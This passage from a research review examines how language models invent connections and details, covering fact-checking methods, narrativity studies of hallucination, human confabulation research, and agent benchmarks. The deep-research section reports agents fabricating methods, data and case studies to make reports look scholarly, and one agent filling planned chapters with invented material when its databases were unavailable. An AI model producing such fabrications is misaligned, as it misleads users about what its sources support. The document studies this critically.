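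In Marinescu and colleagues' example, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both passages are fully reliable, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Allowing for a small doubt about the passages' reliability raises it to 0.32. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59, so FactReasoner counts the claim as supported.

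With Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, the method's verdicts on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already checked scored 0.83 out of 1 for agreement with the human labels, compared with 0.73 for FActScore. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing each claim with the passages retrieved for every other claim. Adding the relations between passages made no difference, mainly because most of the related passages contained the same information. The comparisons also take a lot of computation. A biography with 31 claims and three different passages per claim needs 2,883 comparisons between claims and passages, and thousands more between passages.

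FactReasoner does not represent relations between claims in the text. If the splitter reduces the Lind sentence to the departure and the rejection, the evidence supports both, and the method never checks the false reason. Adding links between claims would not solve this alone, because the method recognises only support, contradiction and equivalence, and the rejection of a design neither implies nor rules out a departure.

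The method could do better if the splitter kept "Lind left because of the rejection" as a claim. FactReasoner compares a claim with one passage at a time, so the judge would never receive the evidence for the two halves together. An accurate judge would find that neither passage gives the reason, and the claim would stay at 0.5, which doesn't count as supported. However, the method would also fail to support a true connection that a reader could only establish by combining two passages.

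### What detectors miss

Other detectors mark unsupported words directly in the text, without splitting it into claims. In principle, they can mark only "because of the rejection" in a sentence. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six sets of human annotations into a benchmark of 6,461 texts, including summaries, biographies, translations and answers to questions. The most consistent detector across these tasks was GPT-5-mini with reasoning on. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.50 for marking the right words and 0.69 for marking the right sentences.

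Human annotators had marked 10,066 unsupported passages. GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 of them and missed the other 2,524. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to sort the missed passages into categories.

| Category | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Probable mistake by the annotators | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Information attributed to the wrong source or subject | 7% |
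| Subjective language | 3% |

"Unsupported detail" includes added purposes and causal explanations, but also added attributes, procedural steps and recommendations. The category contains roughly 280 passages, with no separate count of causes. If GPT-5.4 sorted the passages correctly, the detector truly missed about 900, and almost a third of those were unsupported details.

The true number of missed connections could be higher or lower than these figures. Any overlap counted as a find, so a detector that marked only "engine design" would get credit for finding the false reason in the Lind sentence. GPT-5.4 could also accept a connection as a "modest inference", and the annotation then counted as a mistake. Huang and Lane describe the proportions as approximate because no experts verified them. Many of the texts came from older systems, whose errors differ from those of current models.

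### What a checker of connections would need

To check connections, a checker would have to keep each one as a separate claim, with its direction and strength. For example, "The rejection may have contributed to her departure" needs less evidence than "She left because of the rejection". The judge would then have to look for evidence of the connection itself. Connections would also need their own score, because in a combined score dozens of correct dates could outweigh a few false reasons.

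It would also need better tests. Researchers could adapt the design of *OmniHalluc-L* (2026), a benchmark for models that process video and sound. It pairs each true claim about a video with a false one that keeps the same evidence but assigns it to the wrong speaker, scene or moment. A model gets credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. A version for written text could pair a claim that gives Lind's real reason for leaving with a false claim that Lind left because of the rejected design.

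Training data for checkers may be easier to produce. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) had GPT-4o generate claims from chains of related facts or arguments, then corrupt some of those claims, for example by reversing a relation. Checkers improved more when trained on these more complex claims than on claims generated without such chains, but the overall gains were modest.

The most serious objection is that many connections are reasonable inferences. If the management rejected Lind's design in March and she resigned in April, some annotators would accept that she resigned because of the rejection, while others would want evidence such as a letter or an interview. GPT-5.4 excused modest inferences in *SHAM-Bench*, but models have been lenient about medical causes, which is a reason not to let a model settle such disputes alone.

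A connection can be true even if no source supports it. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial assistants, counts a claim as a hallucination only if the assistant's own evidence does not support it and outside evidence contradicts it. Counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination would have been wrong in 43% to 91% of cases, because further checks confirmed those claims. But this test would miss most invented motives, because outside evidence rarely contradicts them.

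A checker could instead report separately whether a source states the connection, whether annotators consider it a fair inference, and whether any evidence contradicts it. Annotators would still disagree about Lind's resignation in April, but probably not about Mount Fuji and the population of Tokyo.

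## Are invented statements more story-like than true ones?

If models invent details because a story needs them, false statements should tend to read more like stories than true ones. Sui and colleagues tested this by scoring more than 40,000 short replies from conversations for narrativity, the degree to which a text reads as a story. False replies scored higher on average in all three datasets, but only slightly in the one where ChatGPT wrote them. The idea for the test came from research on people, who also invent events and reasons.

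### How people confabulate

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a patient called Henry, whose memory was poor after frontal brain damage. He correctly said that he had a wife and four children, but he thought he had been married for four months rather than 30 years. When asked how he could already have four children, he said he had adopted them. This was also false, but it reconciled his mistake about the marriage with what he knew about his family.

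Most clinical confabulations sound ordinary. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reviews studies in which less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible. Patients more often mistake a habit or a repeated event for something that happened on one occasion. For example, a 67-year-old woman with amnesia said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, which kept her home from school until her mother called the doctor. Her account would have seemed plausible to anyone who didn't know her age.

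A gap in memory is not enough to make a person invent something. Dalla Barba and La Corte reject the idea that patients confabulate to fill such gaps, because patients don't confabulate every time their memory fails. Asked what they did on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, they tend to say they don't know, as healthy people do. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the psychiatrist Bonhoeffer distinguished in 1901 between spontaneous, dream-like confabulations and those that cover an embarrassing gap. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) attributes some passing confabulations to gap-filling, but not the spontaneous ones that patients act on.

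Healthy people also invent things, often reasons. Bortolotti discusses a study in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or colour. Bortolotti accepts that some of them may have seen the chosen pair as brighter. Nisbett and Wilson, though, thought the participants didn't know what had influenced them and gave the kind of reason people usually have for choosing stockings. A model that explains Marta Lind's departure with a quarrel would be doing something similar.

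### Witnesses who had to invent an answer

In 1998 the psychologists Ackil and Zaragoza showed people part of a film and then asked about things that were not in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when certain. After a delay, everyone took a test on which details had been in the film and which had only come up in the interview. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 studies that used this method, with 1,387 participants. People who had been made to invent answers later reported more of these false details as real than those who had not, by an average of 0.61 standard deviations.

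That average depends heavily on study design. The difference was only 0.32 in studies that compared separate groups of people, and the margin of error included zero. It was 1.12 in studies that compared different questions put to the same people, but in those studies, merely asking about a logo on a shirt that had none might have planted the false memory, even without a forced answer.

Some of the studies let one group say "I don't know". People in that group who invented an answer anyway were more likely to stick to it later than people who had to answer. But many people given the option invented nothing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The option reduced invention, as "insufficient evidence" did in Usman's forms.

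The experiments that come closest to testing coherence pressure concern invented causes. In a 2008 study by Chrobak and Zaragoza, described by Riesthuis and colleagues, people watched a camp counsellor lose her balance, fall and knock food off a table. An interviewer falsely told them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say what the prank was, who had played it and how. A week later, people who were warned that some questions had been about invented events showed no clear tendency to remember the prank as real. After eight weeks, people remembered it as real even if they had been warned.

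In 2013 Chrobak and Zaragoza proposed the explanatory role hypothesis, that people are more likely to remember a false event as real if it explains something they witnessed. Their experiments supported it, according to *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility* (Rindal, Chrobak and colleagues, 2017), which reports three more. In these, the experimenter supplied the false event instead of making the witness invent it. People again adopted it more readily when it explained an outcome, and less readily when they had another explanation available. Chrobak, Groves and Otradovich found that people were also more likely to remember a false cause as real when it explained a good or bad outcome, such as a counsellor's promotion, than when it explained a neutral one.

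These experiments measure what people come to believe, while coherence pressure is a hypothesis about what a model writes. The interviewer demanded that witnesses describe a prank, so the results can't show that they would have made one up unprompted. The results may be more relevant to people who read a model's answers. Someone who reads that Lind left after a quarrel might remember the quarrel as fact more easily than a wrong date, because the quarrel explains why she left.

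### Where the comparison with models stops

De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, compare human and machine confabulation and conclude that they are alike mainly in observable behaviour. Both fill gaps with something coherent. In people, confabulation involves failing to track where a memory came from, put events in order or check a recollection before accepting it. A language model has no personal past to misremember, and its "memory gaps" are facts that its training text lacked or that its parameters failed to store.

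Dalla Barba and La Corte's patients make mistakes about their own past, present and future, but their general knowledge usually stays fairly intact, whereas models make mistakes about general knowledge. Studies of patients can therefore suggest hypotheses about models, but testing those hypotheses requires text written by models.

Researchers use the word "confabulation" for different sets of errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer may change if someone asks again. This excludes misconceptions that a model learned from its training text and always repeats. Sui and colleagues treat hallucinations in general as confabulations.

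### How Sui and colleagues scored stories

Sui and colleagues trained several classifiers on Reddit texts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories. They measured a text's narrativity as a classifier's estimate of the probability that it was a story. In tests on pairs of one story and one non-story, the classifiers scored the story higher 81–85% of the time. The researchers then chose the classifier whose judgements of dialogue seemed best to them.

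The classifier's score is a probability, which is an imperfect measure of how story-like a text is. A score of 0.6 means that the text is more likely than not to be a story, but it is not necessarily twice as story-like as a text that scores 0.3. The classifier was also trained on text from Reddit, where a story has room for a beginning and an end, whereas a reply in a conversation may be a single sentence.

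The replies came from three existing datasets. FaithDial contains 21,445 replies that people wrote while playing a well-informed chatbot. Annotators marked whether each reply was hallucinated, partly hallucinated or truthful. BEGIN contains 2,397 replies from people and older models such as GPT-2. The part of HaluEval that Sui and colleagues used has 10,000 true replies, each paired with a plausible false one from ChatGPT.

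| Dataset | Who wrote the false replies | False replies | True replies | Standardised difference | Chance that a false reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 65% |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 64% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 53% |

The standardised difference is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. In FaithDial, that is 0.102 / 0.181, or 0.56. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen false reply scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If there were no difference, that chance would be 50%. Partly hallucinated replies, which the table leaves out, scored in between, at 0.606 in FaithDial and 0.612 in BEGIN.

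FaithDial and BEGIN show a moderate difference in how story-like true and invented statements are, and HaluEval shows hardly any. Among the highest-scoring replies in HaluEval, the true ones were, if anything, slightly more story-like. The top quarter of true replies scored above 0.768, and the top quarter of false replies above 0.759. The false replies still had a higher average, mainly because fewer of them scored very low.

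### What the regressions add

Sui and colleagues also used a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of an outcome, to predict from a reply's narrativity whether it was hallucinated. They counted partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. The fitted formula was

log(odds of hallucination) = 0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity

If narrativity rises by 0.1, the log-odds of hallucination rise by 0.0631, which makes the odds about 6.5% higher (e^0.0631 ≈ 1.065). For a reply whose narrativity goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the predicted probability of hallucination rises from 66.5% to 67.8%.

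With so many replies, even a link this weak is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is almost useless for telling false replies from true ones. The published figures imply a pseudo R-squared of about 0.002, where 0 means the predictor doesn't help at all and values near 1 mean the predictions are nearly perfect.

The regression probably understates the link between invention and narrativity in FaithDial and BEGIN. Sui and colleagues say it covers those two datasets, but its 43,842 replies match the combined size of FaithDial, BEGIN and HaluEval. HaluEval supplies 10,000 of the 13,991 true replies, and these are unusually story-like. Combining the datasets therefore shrinks the gap in average narrativity between invented and true replies to about 0.02, compared with 0.09 in FaithDial alone.

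In a separate regression, Sui and colleagues found that more story-like replies were slightly more coherent, with a pseudo R-squared of 0.004. They measured coherence with DEAM, a program trained to tell natural conversations from ones deliberately made incoherent. They decline to say that narrativity causes coherence.

They say that hallucinated replies are more coherent than true ones, but neither regression compares the coherence of the two, which is the most important comparison for coherence pressure. Narrativity is a poor substitute for coherence, because a proof or a set of instructions can be coherent without being a story.

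### Other reasons for the difference

The largest difference comes from FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, and it may reflect how people chat. Suppose someone asks about dog breeds, and the person playing the chatbot mentions a dog she had as a child. That detail makes her reply more like a story, but it also goes beyond the source she was supposed to use, so annotators could mark the reply as hallucinated even if the dog existed.

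The true replies in FaithDial also include some that annotators called "generic" or "uncooperative". A reply such as "I'm not sure, but it sounds interesting" contains no false information and no story. If there are many of these, part of the gap in narrativity comes from how little content they have.

HaluEval avoids the problem of human authorship, since its false replies come from ChatGPT. However, each serves as a plausible false counterpart to a true reply. A model that produces a falsehood for a dataset may invent different kinds of details from one that runs out of facts halfway through a biography.

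Length could produce the same pattern in all three datasets. A longer reply has more room for both a sequence of events and an unsupported claim, so narrativity and hallucination could rise together without either causing the other. The regression's only predictor is narrativity, so it doesn't adjust for length or subject. Subject could matter too, because a question about someone's life lends itself to a story and may also be harder to answer correctly than a question about the boiling point of water.

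Models can invent details that belong in a story. Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, collected 75,000 passages from 15 models, using New York Times tweets and headlines from a fact-checking site as prompts. Invented quotations were the most common of their six types of hallucination. In response to a prompt about an earthquake in Turkey, one passage quoted a rescuer, Hasan Cetin, on the joy of pulling survivors from the ruins, but the researchers found no evidence that he exists. However, quotations are common in news reports, whether real or invented, and the researchers didn't measure whether the true sentences were less story-like.

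A better test would use long texts from current models. Researchers could check each sentence of generated biographies against sources, then compare the narrativity of supported and unsupported sentences of the same length about the same person. They would also have to vary how strongly the prompt asks for a story, because motives are harder to find in the record than dates.

### Could confabulation be useful?

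Sui and colleagues think researchers are too quick to treat every hallucination as a defect. They argue that a good story helps people make sense of things and is often more persuasive than a structured argument, particularly about health. Stories also help patients rebuild a sense of who they are after an illness or trauma. If a model's tendency to invent is closely tied to its ability to tell a coherent story, removing all hallucination might damage that ability. They suggest that confabulation could be valuable for writing creatively, finding new proteins and drawing legal analogies.

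Bortolotti makes a related argument about people. Someone who invents a reason for choosing a pair of stockings may also come to believe, mistakenly, that the pair was brighter than the others. But she usually has no access to the real cause, which is that the pair was on the right. The invented reason also does more than the real one would to help her see herself as competent and coherent. Bortolotti cites psychological evidence that people who see themselves this way use information better and pursue their goals with more resilience.

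That benefit goes to the person who gives the explanation. A user who reads that Lind left Halden after a quarrel doesn't feel more competent as a result, and her new belief about Lind may be false. Stories are also persuasive, which makes a false one more harmful. The uses that Sui and colleagues propose are more convincing, because a novelist doesn't need the events to have happened and a chemist can test a suggested protein in the laboratory.

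HaluEval's true replies had an average narrativity of 0.638, almost as high as the false ones, so Sui and colleagues' evidence does not show that a good story needs invented facts. They plan experiments to test whether people benefit more from story-like falsehoods than from plain facts. These experiments should also include true replies written as stories, which might offer the same benefits without misleading anyone.

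## Do errors gather on the links between facts?

A narrativity score applies to a whole reply, so it can't show which statements are false. A more direct test is to sort the errors by the role each one plays in the text. If coherence pressure is real, claims that connect facts should be false more often than other claims. Researchers have sorted errors this way in encyclopedia articles, chat summaries and research reports, and unsupported inferences or invented filler are often among the most common types. But none of them also sorted the correct statements, so their figures can't show whether connecting claims are false more often than others.

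### What a share of errors leaves out

Suppose a model writes a biography of Marta Lind that contains 100 claims. Ten are false, and four of those ten are connecting claims, so connections account for 40% of the errors. That would be a lot if only 20 of the 100 claims were connections. If 40 were, connections would have no more errors than one would expect. The figure that settles the matter is a ratio:

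ratio = P(error | connecting) / P(error | other)

The ratio is the proportion of connecting claims that are false divided by the proportion of all other claims that are false. A ratio of 1 means that errors don't gather on connections, and a ratio of 2 means that a connecting claim is twice as likely to be false as any other claim.

| Connecting claims in the biography | False connecting claims | False other claims | Ratio |
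|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 2.7 |
| 40 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 1.0 |
| 60 | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.4 |

The same 40% is therefore compatible with errors clustering strongly in connecting claims or being rarer there than elsewhere. If s is the share of errors that are connecting claims and c is the share of all claims that are connecting claims, the error rate among connecting claims divided by the rate among other claims is s(1 − c) / (c(1 − s)). This ratio doesn't depend on the total number of errors, so a study that reports only s is missing only c. Annotators could estimate c by taking a sample of all the claims, including the true ones, and labelling each as connecting or not.

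The labels must describe what a claim does, whether or not the claim is correct. "Gives a reason for an event" is usable because it covers correct reasons as well as wrong ones, unlike "improper link", which applies only to links already judged to be errors.

A ratio above 1 can also arise without any coherence pressure. A claim that links two facts is wrong if either fact is wrong. If each fact has an independent 5% chance of being false, a claim that links two of them has an almost 10% chance of being false, even if the model never invents a link. The ratio would be about 2. Annotators can avoid this problem by counting only links between two true facts.

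### Encyclopedia articles with sources

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents STORM, a system that researches a topic on the web and writes an encyclopedia article about it. One model plays a series of Wikipedia writers with different interests, and another plays an expert who answers their questions from search results. STORM then drafts an outline, and GPT-4 writes each section from the documents that best match the section's headings. Because GPT-4 writes from sources, missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for its errors than it would be for errors in a biography written from memory.

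A smaller model, Mistral 7B-Instruct, classified 84.83% of the sentences as supported by their citations. One of the researchers then read all the sentences classified as unsupported in 10 articles. Some were false alarms, such as sentences that the source did support. The real errors fell into three main types.

| Type of error | Article | What STORM wrote | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|---|
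| Improper inferential linking | Lahaina, a town in Hawaii | Religion has been the most important part of life in Lahaina throughout its history | An account of religion in Hawaiian life that never mentions Lahaina |
| Inaccurate paraphrasing | The 2022 explosion on the Crimean Bridge | The bridge reached completion in June 2020 | The bridge opened to freight trains in June 2020, but a passenger train had crossed it in December 2019 |
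| Citing irrelevant sources | LK-99, a material | People have compared LK-99's performance with that of video games such as *Battlefield 2042* | A guide to the best settings for the game |

Improper linking was the most common of the three error types in the table, so it must make up more than a third of those errors. By the formula above, the ratio would be greater than 1 if no more than a third of STORM's sentences drew inferences of this kind, whether correct or not. Nobody counted those sentences, and ten articles read by one person are a small sample.

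The categories also don't match the definition of a connecting claim. The sentence about Lahaina applies a statement about Hawaii to one town, which is an unsupported inference but not a claim about cause, motive or time order. The sentence about LK-99 makes a comparison, so it is a connecting claim, but the researchers filed it under bad citations. Sorting the same errors by the relation each one states could give quite different shares.

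Shao and colleagues also asked ten experienced Wikipedia editors to compare 20 of STORM's articles with articles on the same topics from a simpler search-based system. Two editors judged each pair, and they preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons. The researchers set aside three of the other 14 because the editor's preference contradicted that editor's own ratings. In more than half of the remaining 11, the editor had rated STORM's article as less verifiable. Shao and colleagues traced the low ratings to speculation and to unverifiable connections, either between two sources or between a source and the topic.

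In their comments, the editors complained about unrelated material 11 times and about emotional or biased wording 12 times. One editor objected to a long digression about the rock band KISS in an article on the 2022 AFL Grand Final. Another wrote that an article on Typhoon Hinnamnor shouldn't link the storm to climate change "unless explicitly connected by the source". Checking each claim separately could miss this kind of error.

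On average, the editors rated STORM's articles higher for organisation than the simpler system's, at 4.00 against 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings for verifiability were almost the same, at 3.80 for STORM and 3.85 for the simpler system. But the editors often disagreed with one another.

### Plausible guesses in chat summaries

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, found a type of error that older systems hardly ever made. They asked GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller language model, to summarise short everyday conversations. Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that contradicted the conversation or had no evidence in it, and a third sorted the errors by type. The researchers then compared these errors with those of BART, an older model trained specifically to write summaries.

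About 38% of the language models' errors were "circumstantial inferences", details that the conversation suggests but never states, compared with 1% of BART's. In one conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter". That may be right, but Cameron could also be talking to a partner.

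Ferracane and colleagues explain the gap in the conversation with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Cameron and Peyton know how they are related, so neither mentions it. A reader of the summary doesn't know, and the model supplies an answer. The researchers think such guesses are sometimes reasonable, and even useful when a conversation is hard to follow. They worry more about medical conversations, where a model might infer from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

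The language models almost certainly made more of these guesses than BART did. A type of error can take up a larger share just because other types have become rarer, but that can't explain the whole jump from 1% to 38%. If the language models made no more of these guesses than BART, then BART must have made 38 times as many errors overall. Over 30% of the language models' summaries contained an error, so BART would have averaged at least 11 errors per summary of a short chat. However, the language models' summaries were often longer and more intricate, which gave them more room to guess.

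It is less clear that the language models made more false connections. "Peyton is Cameron's daughter" relates two people, not two facts. The study counts some false connections, such as putting events in the wrong order, as logical errors. Logical errors made up 17% of the language models' errors and more than half of the older summarisers' errors. The language models may therefore have invented more background while getting more of the connections right. The figures can't confirm this because they don't separate false connections from other logical errors.

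Automatic detectors had trouble with the language models' summaries. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on summaries with errors and its accuracy on summaries without them, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Older summarisers | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval, which generates questions and compares the answers | 45.0% | 39.8% |
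| SummaC-Conv, which tests whether the source implies the summary | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly, with examples | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, with a separate prompt for each type of error, with examples | 75.6% | 70.3% |

The last method is the researchers' own. One prompt defines circumstantial inference and asks for passages that fit the definition, and another checks each passage against the conversation. This method found noticeably more of these inferences than the others, but it marked the exact words poorly, scoring 33 out of 100 on the language models' summaries. The two linguists' markings agreed at 67 on a similar measure, so even people often differed over where an error began and ended. Current models would probably do better than the ChatGPT of that time.

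### Research agents that complete the outline

A deep research agent is a program that searches the web over many steps and then writes a report. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 reports by such agents. Five language models proposed categories of failure, and human experts helped reduce these to 14. The table shows the largest category and four others that relate to invented material.

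| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Strategic content fabrication | 18.95% |
| Insufficient external information | 16.30% |
| Failure to verify information | 8.72% |
| Rigid planning | 5.60% |
| Failure to integrate information | 2.91% |

Strategic content fabrication means inventing methods, data or case studies to make a report look more scholarly. "Strategic" suggests a motive, but we can't tell from a finished report whether the model had one. Failure to integrate information is closer to a false connection. It covers contradictions, faulty logic and unsupported claims that arise when an agent combines several sources, and it is one of the smaller categories. Of the three requirements for coherence, these agents seem to have had more trouble with completeness than with connection.

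An outline can lead an agent to invent content. In one case, a user asked Perplexity's agent for a review of 20 years of research on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, including statistics from publication databases. The agent planned 11 chapters. When it couldn't access the databases, it kept to the plan and filled each section with invented material. The researchers classified this as rigid planning rather than fabrication, so the 18.95% for fabrication may not include all the fabricated content.

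The prompts were demanding. One required a research paper of at least 6,000 words on why people accept misinformation, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 references. An agent that hasn't run a study has to fill the results section with findings from other studies or make some up. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took their 100 topics from an earlier benchmark, and experts rewrote its short questions to specify length, scope and format. Most of the systems tested on both versions cited their sources less accurately when answering the longer prompts.

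We would expect this drop from coherence pressure, because the topics stayed the same while the demands on the text grew. But the longer prompts also required more facts, and ones that were harder to find. The researchers attribute the drop to the greater difficulty and the stricter citation requirements.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term "synthesis hallucination" for cases where an agent lacks enough evidence and writes content that its sources only weakly support, often because the report's structure requires something in that place. They had two agents write 100 reports each, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other on a model called Step-3.5-Flash, and used GPT-5 to judge the results.

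| Reports with this failure | GPT-5 agent | Step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Drifting from the goal or the required format | 51 | 7 |
| Ignoring contradictions or relying too much on some sources | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The Step agent kept to its instructions much more closely, but it also invented much more. Yu and colleagues conclude that it fabricated data to meet the structural requirements. That does not fully explain the GPT-5 agent's results, where synthesis hallucination appeared in 20 of the 51 reports that drifted from its instructions and in only 5 of the 49 that did not. Difficult topics may have caused both the drift and the hallucination.

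The comparison between the two agents has other weaknesses. They used different models as well as different software, and GPT-5 judged reports from an agent that ran on GPT-5. The definition of synthesis hallucination also suggests that a structural demand produced the unsupported claim, but the judge has tested only whether the claim has support.

### Scientific papers rebuilt from a summary

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of gap-filling in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*. They reduced 51 recent papers on artificial intelligence to overviews of about 460 words each. They gave a coding agent each overview, along with the paper's figures, tables, reference list, section headings and, where available, code. The agent then had to write the full paper, supplying a great deal that the overview left out.

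GPT-5.4 extracted every checkable claim from the new paper and compared it with the original. A second agent re-examined the apparent contradictions. The researchers counted only major contradictions, such as incorrect numbers or descriptions of a method. They checked 97 of these by hand and found that 96% were real errors.

They also scored presentation from 1 to 5, which mainly measures how many of the original's key points the new paper covers. The agents were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and in one setup several Claude agents worked as a team.

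| Agent and model | Presentation | Major contradictions per paper | Share in the method and experiment sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 | 71% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 73% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 | 84% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 | 80% |
| Claude team, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 | 79% |

Across the five setups that Miyai and colleagues compared, presentation quality and hallucination were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), and both companies' newer models improved on both measures. Miyai and colleagues nevertheless describe a clear trade-off between the two. It does appear when the newer models are compared with each other: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 presented its papers better than Codex with GPT-5.4 but made more than three times as many errors. Five setups are too few to establish a general rule, but they offer no evidence that a better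 paper must contain more false statements. In Yu and colleagues' study, the agent that invented less also scored higher for the quality of its reports.

Most of the contradictions were in the methods and experiments sections. The introduction, where a paper argues for its importance and links its idea to a problem, averaged fewer than one contradiction for every agent. This seems to be evidence against errors clustering on the links between facts, but methods and experiments sections are full of exact details that can contradict the original, and the results don't include the total number of claims in each section.

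For example, one of the original papers describes a way to animate groups of people, with a penalty when two characters come too close together. In rebuilding the paper, Claude Code added a second penalty for characters who move too far apart, which is plausible and makes the formula look more complete. Claude Code also wrote that the method positions every new character relative to the first, although the original allows any earlier character to be the reference point. Both errors fill gaps in a description rather than invent a cause or a motive.

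The counting rule misses other kinds of errors. If a claim was absent from the original but didn't contradict it, the researchers classed it as neutral. An invented reason for choosing a certain dataset would usually be neutral, so the experiment is poor at finding invented motives.

Miyai and colleagues also repeated the task for 12 of the papers, this time giving the models a longer overview of about 1,490 words. Sonnet 4.6's major contradictions fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper, and its presentation score rose from 3.83 to 4.17. Sonnet 4's contradictions fell less, from 8.8 to 5.8. The required sections were the same in both versions, so the extra information must have made the difference. Most of Sonnet 4.6's errors therefore depended on missing knowledge, but as with o3's biographies, coherence pressure may also have contributed.

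### Which studies could supply the ratio?

The ratio cannot be calculated from any of these studies' published results, and calculating it would take more work for some studies than for others.

| Source | What the researchers classified | What the ratio still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Unsupported sentences in 10 articles | The types of the supported sentences |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Errors in chat summaries | The types of the correct statements |
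| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Failures in whole reports | A check of individual claims |
| Yu and colleagues | Whole reports, by the failures in them | A check of individual claims |
| Miyai and colleagues | All checkable claims, by accuracy | A label for what each claim does |

Miyai and colleagues' method comes closest to answering this question because it already extracts both true and false claims. A further step could label whether each claim links facts. It would also have to separate the neutral claims into harmless general statements and inventions, or invented motives would count as correct.

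Ferracane and colleagues have published their annotations, and chat summaries are short enough for people to label every statement. Suppose 20% of all statements in the summaries, right or wrong, were inferences about things the speakers left unsaid. With 38% of the errors in that group, the ratio of its error rate to that of other statements would be 0.38 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.62), or about 2.5. If such inferences made up 38% of all statements, the ratio would be 1. Either result would cover inferences in general, so to measure the ratio for claims that connect facts, annotators would have to label causes, motives and time order separately.

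### Seeing a connection in unrelated events

A model might also write false connections because it accepts them too readily. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. Illusory pattern perception means seeing a meaningful relationship in evidence that doesn't support one. They gave three tasks from psychology to nine language models and to about 100 people per task.

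One task described two events and asked how likely it was that they were connected. In one of its two stories, the reader is hoping for a promotion. The day before the decision, emails between the reader's boss and a coworker suddenly increase, and the reader then doesn't get the promotion. People and models rated the connection from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain". Over the two stories, people's ratings averaged 4.34 and the models' averaged 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24 and the much older GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44, so the tendency to see a connection doesn't simply disappear as models improve.

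The models did respond to evidence. The researchers wrote one version in which the order of events was evidence against a connection and another in which records proved the connection.

| Model | Evidence against a connection | Ambiguous | Evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

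GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous version almost as highly as the one with proof. If it accepted ambiguity as readily when writing about Marta Lind, it could present a rejected design as the cause of a later resignation without any document that connects them.

The other two tasks concerned groups. In one, the models read 26 statements about one animal community and 13 about another, and chose a teammate from one of them. Both communities had the same share of good behaviour, 18 of 26 and 9 of 13. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time and the models 15%. In a similar choice between two companies, the figures were 40% and 31%.

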